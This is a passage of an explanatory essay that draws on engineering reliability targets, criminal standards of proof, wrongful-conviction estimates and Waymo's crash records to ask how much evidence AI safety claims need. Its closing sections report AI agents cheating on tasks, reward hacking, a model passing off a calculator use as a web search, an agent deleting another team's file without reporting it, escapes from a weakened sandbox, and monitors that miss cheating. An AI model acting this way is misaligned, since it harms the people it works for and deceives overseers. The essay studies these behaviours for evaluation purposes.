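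A regulator who required an AI developer to prove that a risk was only one in 10 million would therefore probably get an invented number, or one based on an argument whose chance of being flawed was far higher than one in 10 million. Zamalloa-Chion shares this worry, and doesn't want AI companies to make clever arguments for tiny probabilities of doom or rules to encourage such arguments.

This is no reason to accept more risk from AI than from buildings. When engineers know less about a load, they use a wider margin. If the standard deviation of the load in the beam example doubles from 20 to 40, β falls from 3.9 to 2.8 and failure becomes about 50 times as likely. To restore the original β, the designer has to raise the average strength from 300 to 354. Developers can't make an AI model stronger in this way, but they can reduce the load on it by limiting what it may do without a person's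 approval. EN 1990 also allows engineers to manage risk by restricting the load, for example with a weight limit on a bridge. However, a margin protects only against the dangers it covers, so making a roof strong enough to hold twice the expected snow does not make it fireproof.

Building standards also offer an argument for demanding less assurance. Where loads or strengths are very uncertain, as with many earthquakes, JCSS recommends a lower reliability target, because a high one would be too expensive to meet. ASCE 7-22 aims to keep the chance that an earthquake will bring down a building to 1% in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. That is around seven times the chance it allows that one beam in an ordinary building will fail gradually under other loads. An AI developer could claim the same allowance by arguing that nobody can yet make AI more reliable at a reasonable price.

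However, JCSS sets its targets for structures whose failure would cost at most about nine times as much as building them. For larger losses it recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, and it warns that the analysis may show the structure should not be built at all. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe is much closer to that case than to an ordinary building in an earthquake zone.

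## Criminal justice: judging the single case

A jury must decide whether a person committed a particular crime, a single event that nobody can repeat or test. In the United States, Britain, Canada and many other countries, it may convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Canada's Supreme Court has said that this standard does not require absolute certainty. The law therefore accepts that juries will convict some innocent people.

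English juries may once have applied a standard closer to zero risk. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) retells the usual account, which some historians dispute. In it, jurors feared damnation if they condemned an innocent person, so any doubt, however far-fetched, was enough to acquit, and few trials ended in conviction. Courts gradually moved to reasonable doubt from the late 18th century, and the phrase may first have appeared in the Boston Massacre trials of the 1770s.

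### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Among other jurists, John Fortescue chose twenty instead of ten, and Matthew Hale chose five.

If Blackstone's ratio compares harms, convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. By the B/(B + L) rule, with L ten times B, a jury should convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1/11, so the probability of guilt must be above 10/11, or about 91%. Fortescue's ratio gives a threshold of 95%, and Hale's gives 83%.

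No threshold can guarantee that ten guilty people go free for each innocent person convicted, though people also read the ratio that way. The actual count depends on how strong the cases that come to trial are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains. Suppose juries in two cities both apply the 91% threshold and judge every probability correctly. In one city, 900 of 1,000 defendants are 95% likely to be guilty and the other 100 are 50% likely. The juries convict 45 innocent people and acquit 50 guilty ones, a ratio of about one to one. In the other city, 100 defendants are 99% likely to be guilty and 900 are 80% likely, so the juries convict one innocent person and acquit 720 guilty ones.

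A regulator would have the same problem if it counted how many sound AI systems it rejected for each faulty one it approved. That ratio would depend on which systems developers submitted as well as on how strict the regulator was.

### Putting a number on reasonable doubt

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reviews surveys that asked judges and jurors what probability of guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires. In one from around 1970, American judges gave an average of 8.9 out of 10, while 69 jurors in Illinois gave 7.9. The same jurors put the ordinary civil standard almost as high, at 7.3, although it requires only that a claim is more likely true than not.

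Averages also hide disagreement among judges. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) reprints the answers of ten federal judges in one New York district. Nine gave figures from 76% to 95%, and the tenth wouldn't give one. In McCauliff's own survey, 21 of the 171 federal judges who gave a figure said 100%.

Most courts don't want jurors to have a number, and many appeal courts tell trial judges not to define reasonable doubt at all. In 1887 an Indiana court upheld a judge's refusal to tell the jury about Blackstone's ratio. But there is some evidence that numbers work better than words. In mock trials described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, changing the verbal definition of the standard didn't affect the verdicts. When the researchers instead gave the standard as 51%, 71% or 91%, the higher figures led to more acquittals.

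Courts have also seen lawyers misuse numbers. In a Los Angeles robbery trial in the 1960s, a prosecutor had a mathematics instructor multiply the supposed frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a beard, a moustache and a yellow car. This gave a one in 12 million chance that a random couple would match, and the jury convicted a couple who did. The prosecutor had no data for the frequencies, and multiplying them assumed that beards and moustaches are unrelated. Even if the answer had been right, it would not have been the probability that the couple were innocent. Among 24 million couples, about two would match, so a matching couple would have roughly an even chance of being innocent. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

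In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed setting the threshold by the harms of the two errors, as in the calculation above. But he saw reasons not to give jurors a figure, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Kaplan's *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. A threshold of 99.5% would sound like permission for one wrongful conviction in every 200, and the right threshold should vary with the crime and the defendant.

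Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, objected to the whole approach in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He argued that a jury that convicts at a stated 95% probability of guilt tells the defendant it will take a one-in-twenty risk of punishing him for a crime he didn't commit. Tribe accepted that any system of trials will convict some innocent people, but he thought a jury that tries to be certain and sometimes fails treats the defendant with more respect than one that aims at an error rate.

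Tribe also doubted that the harm of an error is fixed, since a lynching is worse than a mistaken conviction after a fair trial. And if jurors set the threshold for each defendant, they could lower it because they hope they have the right person. He thought lawmakers were better placed to use a model like Kaplan's.

The argument from respect gives no reason to keep an AI system's threshold secret. The people who need respect here are those the system might harm, and they have good reason to want to know the threshold. Tribe's argument for separating the job of setting the threshold from the job of judging whether it is met applies very well to AI, because a developer who sets the threshold after seeing the test results can always find one that its model passes.

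### How often juries convict innocent people

Wrongful convictions are hard to count because courts don't know which of the people they convict are innocent. Justice Antonin Scalia put the American error rate at 0.027% by dividing the number of known exonerations by the number of all felony convictions, which assumes that every wrongful conviction has been discovered. About 95% of felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and hardly anyone re-examines them.

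Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied death sentences, where the search for mistakes is most thorough. Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly. Death sentences account for less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but about 12% of known exonerations.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. This figure underestimates how many were innocent, because many had only recently arrived on death row and more than a third had had their sentences reduced, usually to life in prison. Once prisoners left death row, their exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of its earlier level, because far fewer people were still working on their cases.

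Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. They counted each prisoner only while he was under threat of execution, and estimated that if everyone stayed under that threat, 4.1% would be exonerated within 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

To reach their estimate of 4.1%, the researchers assumed that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. That is probably false, because courts and governors are more willing to reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, and more careful before an execution. As a check, the researchers instead assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and that those with reduced sentences were twice as likely as the average prisoner to be exonerated. The estimate rose only to 4.4%. If a tenth of the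 exonerated prisoners were guilty, the original estimate would fall to 3.7%. The researchers call 4.1% conservative, mainly because some innocent prisoners never prove their innocence.

An earlier study by the law professor Michael Risinger estimated that DNA testing would have exonerated 3.3% of the people sentenced to death between 1982 and 1989 for murders that included rape. The estimate rests on only 11 exonerations, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from under 2% to about 6%. The two estimates agree fairly well, but neither applies to burglary or fraud, which prosecutors and courts handle very differently.

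An error rate of 4% is compatible with a threshold of 91%, because the threshold allows a 9% chance of innocence in the weakest case that leads to conviction, and most cases should be stronger. The same error rate isn't compatible with a threshold of 99.5% unless jurors are much worse at judging probabilities than they think. They may well be, because they can judge only the evidence they see. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that perjury or false accusation contributed to about 65% of known American exonerations, and official misconduct to about 62%. Raising the threshold from 91% to 95% does little to protect defendants when police hide evidence.

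### The cost of wrongful acquittals

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science who turned to law, thought that the reasonable-doubt standard protects defendants at the expense of future victims. He estimated that, in a single year, violent offenders whom the courts had wrongly released committed 112,000 violent felonies, while wrongful convictions had 24,000 victims, including people harmed by the real offenders who stayed free. These figures appear in *The Law's Flaws*, a review of his book on the subject in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books.

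Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, proposed a lower standard of proof for repeat offenders. He assumed that an acquitted repeat offender who is guilty will commit 1.2 serious crimes in the next three years, about the length of the prison term he avoided. He put the harm of a wrongful conviction at 2.2, counting 1 for the innocent person's imprisonment and 1.2 for the crimes the real offender commits while free. The threshold for conviction is then 2.2/(2.2 + 1.2), or 65%. For first offenders, who reoffend about a third as often, the threshold is 85%, which he considered close enough to proof beyond reasonable doubt to keep the existing standard.

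These results depend heavily on counting years of wrongful imprisonment as no worse than one serious crime. If that imprisonment is ten times as bad, the threshold for repeat offenders rises to 90%. On the other hand, acquitting the innocent defendant would also leave the real offender free, unless the police then caught him. Without those 1.2 crimes, Laudan's formula gives a threshold of 45%, so juries would convict some people who were probably innocent.

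A lower standard would also change who comes to trial. If juries convicted people with criminal records on weaker evidence, police would have more reason to arrest them and less reason to keep looking for anyone else. *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* instead argues that two of Laudan's claims are inconsistent. He complains that the reasonable doubt standard acquits too many guilty people, but he also argues that it isn't a genuine standard, because it depends on how confident jurors feel rather than how strong the evidence is.

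Laudan was right that some of the harm from a strict standard of proof falls on people who never appear in court. But his calculation is too sensitive to its assumptions to show that juries should convict at a 65% probability of guilt.

### Evidence about a group

Kaplan's approach implies that a high enough probability of guilt is always sufficient to convict, but philosophers have invented cases in which it seems not to be. In one, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue a spectator picked at random. The chance that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, just over the civil standard, but it seems wrong to make the spectator pay on that evidence alone. In another, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict any of them on that figure. They might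 well convict on the word of an eyewitness who is less than 99% reliable.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence needs a causal connection to what this particular defendant did, which an eyewitness's memory has and the proportion of prisoners who joined in lacks. David Enoch and colleagues ask whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant were innocent. The witness would probably have told a different story, while the statistic would have stayed much the same. They connect this to incentives, because a prisoner who knows that the statistic will convict him anyway has no legal reason to stay out of the attack. Martin Smith argues that a false eyewitness report calls for an explanation, such as bad light or a lie, whereas a prisoner turning out to be the innocent one does not, because one of the hundred had to be innocent.

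Some writers think the intuition is a bias. Eyewitnesses often make mistakes, and a court that prefers their testimony to better statistics will convict more innocent people. American appeal courts have already upheld convictions that relied only on a match found by searching a DNA database, which is almost entirely statistical evidence. Smith puts these matches in the same category as the prisoners' statistic, but Enoch and colleagues do not.

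A passenger who gets into a self-driving car because the fleet has a good record is also relying on group statistics, but this seems much less troubling than convicting the prisoner. Doctors likewise prescribe drugs based on average trial results, which raises no question of fairness to the drug. The objections about fairness and incentives apply to judging people, so a fleet-wide success rate can be a good enough reason to rely on one system in one case, provided the case is typical.

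It is hard to know whether a single case is typical, because the same case belongs to many groups with different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. When US customs officers caught Charles Shonubi smuggling heroin from Nigeria in 1991, prosecutors used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and data on toll collectors would have suggested a very different amount.

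For example, an AI that renews prescriptions might be right 99% of the time overall, but 99.9% of the time for the 95% of patients whose health is stable and only 82% for the rest. A physician whose patient has failing kidneys should use the 82%. If nobody has measured that group separately, the 99% is weak evidence about this patient. Enoch's test is useful here too, because the overall record is the same whether or not the AI is about to make a mistake with this patient, while a recent blood test might differ.

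The original puzzle arises again when people use an AI's output against someone. Suppose 99% of the people an AI flags for benefit fraud are guilty. If officials stop payments to everyone flagged without looking at the individual files, the innocent 1% have the same complaint as the innocent prisoner.

### The ladder of legal standards

The law requires different amounts of evidence for several decisions, the last of which is criminal conviction. The table combines the American standards in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* with the figures from the ten New York judges.

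| Standard | What it allows | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop, or a frisk for weapons | No agreed figure |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | No agreed figure; may be below 50% |
| Substantial probability | Some detention before trial; court orders to stop an activity | Above probable cause |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil judgments | Just over 50% |
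| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights; many fraud judgments | 60–75% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 76–95% |

The required evidence rises with the harm a mistake would cause. An unjustified stop may delay someone for a few minutes, while a wrongful conviction may imprison them for decades. The lower standards also let officials collect the evidence that the higher ones require. An officer with reasonable suspicion may stop someone, and what the officer finds may provide probable cause for an arrest. If police needed proof beyond reasonable doubt before searching a house, they would rarely be able to gather that proof. The decision-maker changes too, since a police officer can make a stop alone, but a conviction after a contested trial requires a judge or jury.

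When the US Supreme Court chose the standard of proof for ending parents' rights in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), it considered whether a mistake could be undone. New York had required only a preponderance of the evidence. According to McCauliff, the Court reasoned that if a judge wrongly refused to end the parents' rights, the child would stay in foster care or an institution, and the state could try again later. If a judge wrongly ended them, the parents would lose the child for good. The Court therefore required clear and convincing evidence. The dissenting justices thought the Court gave too little weight to the child's interest in a permanent home.

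AI regulators could use a similar ladder of standards, but they would need to define the steps more clearly. Judges surveyed in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* gave almost the same percentage for probable cause as for preponderance of the evidence. Yet courts have said that probable cause, unlike preponderance, doesn't require a belief to be more likely true than false. If judges can't tell two standards apart, they may apply them as if they were one.

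### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

A standard of proof sets how much evidence is enough, and the burden of proof determines who loses when there isn't enough. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden, so a defendant can win without offering any evidence. For a new drug, the company has to prove its case. In the Benzene case, the Supreme Court put the burden on the regulator.

The presumption of innocence tells jurors to treat the defendant as innocent until they have heard the whole case, because a person accused of a crime deserves as much freedom and respect as the accuser. Jurors can follow it without believing that the defendant is probably innocent, and Tribe noted that many may suspect that most people on trial are guilty.

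That reason doesn't apply to an untested AI system, which loses no liberty when people decline to use it. Its developer could argue for a presumption in the system's favour, since the law lets companies sell most software without proving it safe, and people who would have benefited lose out if regulators refuse a sound system. The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is stronger when the possible harm is serious. The developer has the model, the data and the money to test it, while the people at risk usually have none of these and may not have agreed to the risk. Each side of the AI debate tries to put the burden on the other.

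Blackstone's ratio can support distrust of an AI system if trusting a faulty one is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one. A jury that isn't sure has to acquit, and the prosecution usually can't try the defendant again, but a regulator that isn't sure about an AI system can ask for more tests.

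## What an operating record can show

A regulator unsure about a system can let people use it for a while and count the failures. If there are none, the length of the record limits how high the true failure rate could be.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any p that would have produced it less than 5% of the time, so the highest p still possible satisfies:

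(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3, or:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1%. After ten, the rule gives 30%, while the exact calculation gives 26%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one needs 58% more trials to support the same claim as a tester who sees none.

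Besides catching every failure, testers have to draw the trials at random from the conditions of real use, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out.

### A billion flight-hours

Showing from an operating record that an aircraft meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would require three billion flight-hours without one. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft, or 340 years for a test fleet of 1,000.

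Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that they rarely fail together takes just as long. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for n hours without failing, someone who knows nothing else about it can expect only even odds that it will run for another n hours without failing.

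Aircraft do meet the target, as far as anyone can tell from their safety record. Their makers examine the design and construction closely enough to be confident that few faults remain, and use testing to support that confidence.

### The mileage a car would need

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. The rule of three applies again here, since 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

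Waymo, a robotaxi company, has driven almost that far. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had on surface streets with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
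|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts here follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

The latest peer-reviewed study, which Waymo's researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. In the newer figures, the cars do least well in front-to-rear crashes, where 88 caused injuries, compared with 169 expected.

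A single city's record can still be very weak evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, a 100% reduction from the roughly 1.9 expected of human drivers over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no such crashes.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose the benchmark and did the calculations, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate at 68% below that of human drivers, and its injury-crash rate at 81% below. Because chance affects a count as small as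 64, the true figure for the overall crash rate could be anywhere from 59% to 75% below.

The two analyses agree on injuries overall but differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from the minor collisions that IIHS included. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. This correction is reasonable because crowded streets have more crashes, but it can make human drivers look worse than a citywide average would.

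Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes. Waymo raises its benchmark for minor injuries to allow for this, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It doesn't adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it should in those two comparisons.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than drivers in general, and still had 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

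Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to hurt. However, airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. Overall, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people on the streets where they operate is very strong. There is no comparable evidence for other companies, because federal rules make them report crashes but not mileage.

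### What nobody knows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for the result to be statistically significant. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. None, some or all of the three Waymo crashes in the table's top row might have been fatal, and even three fatal crashes would be in line with the human average.

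Whether a death counts also depends on the definition. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in which, according to the police, another car hit the man first. Waymo's method counts every crash in which its car made contact, regardless of fault. RAND's requirement of 275 million miles rises to 435 million with one death on the record and 578 million with two.

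If Waymo's cars really cause 80% fewer deaths than the human average, a record of 500 million miles would have about a 70% chance of showing that they are better. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June, judging by the total of just over 220 million that Waymo (2026) gave for the end of March. At that pace, it would reach 500 million in the summer of 2027.

Until then, the case that the cars save lives depends on inference from less severe crashes. That inference is plausible, since many causes of road deaths, such as speeding and drunk driving, also cause injuries. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a rare fault that caused only deaths wouldn't show up in the injury figures.

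### Giving credit for prior evidence

The rule of three doesn't use anything people know about a system before the trials begin. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, which uses some of this knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative version needs only one or two figures that engineers can defend, and uses the worst case for the rest.

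Suppose engineers have studied a self-driving car and are 90% confident that its death rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate, h. The method assumes that the other 10% of the probability lies just above h. A car only slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest kind of bad car to catch, because a much worse one would soon have killed someone. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is worse than a human driver are:

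(0.10/0.90) × e^(−0.99hn)

The odds start at 1 to 9, which is 90% confidence, and have to fall to 1 to 19 for 95% confidence. With h at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The required distance depends heavily on the starting confidence.

| Confidence before any driving | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
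| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Engineers who start out doubtful need more miles of driving than RAND calculated, and those who start out 95% confident need none. The method therefore relies less on driving and much more on the engineers' initial judgement, which gives a company that wants to save time a strong incentive to inflate that judgement. For aircraft software, the judgement comes from detailed inspection of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby think such inspection is currently infeasible for AI, whose behaviour is learned from examples and opaque to its makers.

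Bloomfield and Rushby also describe bootstrapping, which spreads the testing out over time. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few have been built. If prior confidence is strong, 10,000 hours of testing can justify that first year, and a clean record in that year can then justify a larger fleet in the second. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping from test results alone but accepts it when there is good prior evidence. Early passengers still face a higher estimated risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider ethical if the early risk is already tolerable.

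### The case for deploying early

Kalra and David Groves (2017), in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, argued that waiting for much safer self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. They compared allowing the cars on the roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and hundreds of thousands more in some, because the cars start preventing deaths sooner and keep improving while people use them.

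One difficulty is that nobody could tell when a car had become 10% safer than a human driver. A fleet would have to drive about 55 billion miles, 200 times as far as Waymo has, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% lower death rate at 95% confidence. A regulator who allowed cars at an apparent 10% improvement might well be allowing cars that were more dangerous than human drivers. The regulator could get an answer sooner by counting injuries, but would then have to assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

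Extra driving can also cancel a small safety advantage. If cheap robotaxis led people to travel 11% further, cars that were 10% safer per mile would prevent no crashes. Waymo's larger advantage is much harder to cancel. The company says that driving would have to rise by more than 80%, but this understates the margin. At an 80% lower crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

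The public may not accept deaths caused by machines, even if they replace a larger number caused by human drivers. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even if driverless cars cut Germany's 3,200 road deaths a year to 320, those 320 would be a disaster. In San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, and the robotaxi dragged the victim for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, probably in part because of its poor initial response. If a few such crashes can stop a programme, releasing cars too early could delay the benefits that Kalra and Groves wanted to bring forward. Surveys on how safe self-driving cars must be suggest this worry is realistic.

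Waymo's cars have already passed the 75% mark on injuries, so anyone who wants to keep them off ordinary city streets needs a reason other than their average safety there.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Developers of language models have far more trials to count than carmakers do, but they replace the model every few months. To try to estimate a new model's failure rate before release, OpenAI researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed personal identifiers, deleted the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. A third model graded the new replies for misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grading to real traffic and compared the results with their forecast. Using real conversations also makes the new model less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

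OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, published in June 2026, covers about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or 7. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the results for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

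Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can probably fix. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right in 7. But across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The simulation did better on the behaviours that changed most, which are the ones that matter for a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which those will be.

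The method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

The forecasts also apply only to the kind of traffic the researchers sampled. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. In a separate experiment on Codex, they used another model to imitate the files and network services the agent would have used, so that it couldn't damage real ones. A judge model picked the imitation as the real session 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would give.

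Outsiders can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside auditor could therefore catch a large misstatement of how often a common failure occurs, but not a small one.

### When the record stops applying

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. Splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, so the company relies on separate checks before each release. If the count restarted with a completely new version, 50 million miles without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show a reduction of about 70% in such crashes, but would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

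Restarting the count after every repair would be too strict. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. A small repair leaves most of the old record relevant, but retraining a language model may change any of its behaviours. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in a retrained model, GPT-5.1.

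A record can also become a poor guide when an unchanged system moves somewhere new. Analysts object that Waymo's figures come only from urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company stopped using freeways in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to return in July. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety".

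ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, despite corrective action after earlier incidents. Another tried to pass police vehicles forming a blockade. Waymo noted that there were no injuries or collisions. Incidents without a collision don't appear in a comparison of crash rates, however many miles it covers. The rule of three also requires independent trials, and three cars making the same mistake in the same place aren't independent.

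A harm that can happen only once has no failure rate to observe. People have used AI chatbots on a large scale for about four years without a global catastrophe. Even if each year counted as an independent trial of the same technology, four years without one would rule out only an annual risk above 53%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, with AI systems that never changed.

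Developers and regulators can count near misses instead, as California did with the construction zones. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of early warning where failure would be irreversible. It works if smaller failures of the same type happen first and somebody notices them. An AI system that behaved well until it was able to do irreversible harm would produce no near misses.

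## What tests and proofs can show about AI models

Before release, testers can give a model a chance to misbehave and record what it does. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

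OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

### What a measured rate means

Each of these figures is an average over 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how often a model would cheat on a particular task. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%, but a company whose work resembled that one scenario should expect cheating in 20% of runs.

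The figures are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but models a few points apart might rank in a different order if Gray Swan repeated the test.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one early set of tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The rate on those tasks doesn't tell us how often the model cheats across everything people ask it to do.

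Testers can miss failures too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses another AI as a monitor to check the record of each test run for cheating. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor caught 80% of the cheating, a measured rate of 0.8% would mean a true rate of 1%.

A low success rate per attempt gives less protection against people who keep trying. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

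Anthropic ran a different kind of test on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Testers put the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that they had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use, where sandboxes should be stronger and many tasks give the model no reason to leave. Most customers also get the same model as Fable 5.2, the version sold to the general public with added protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

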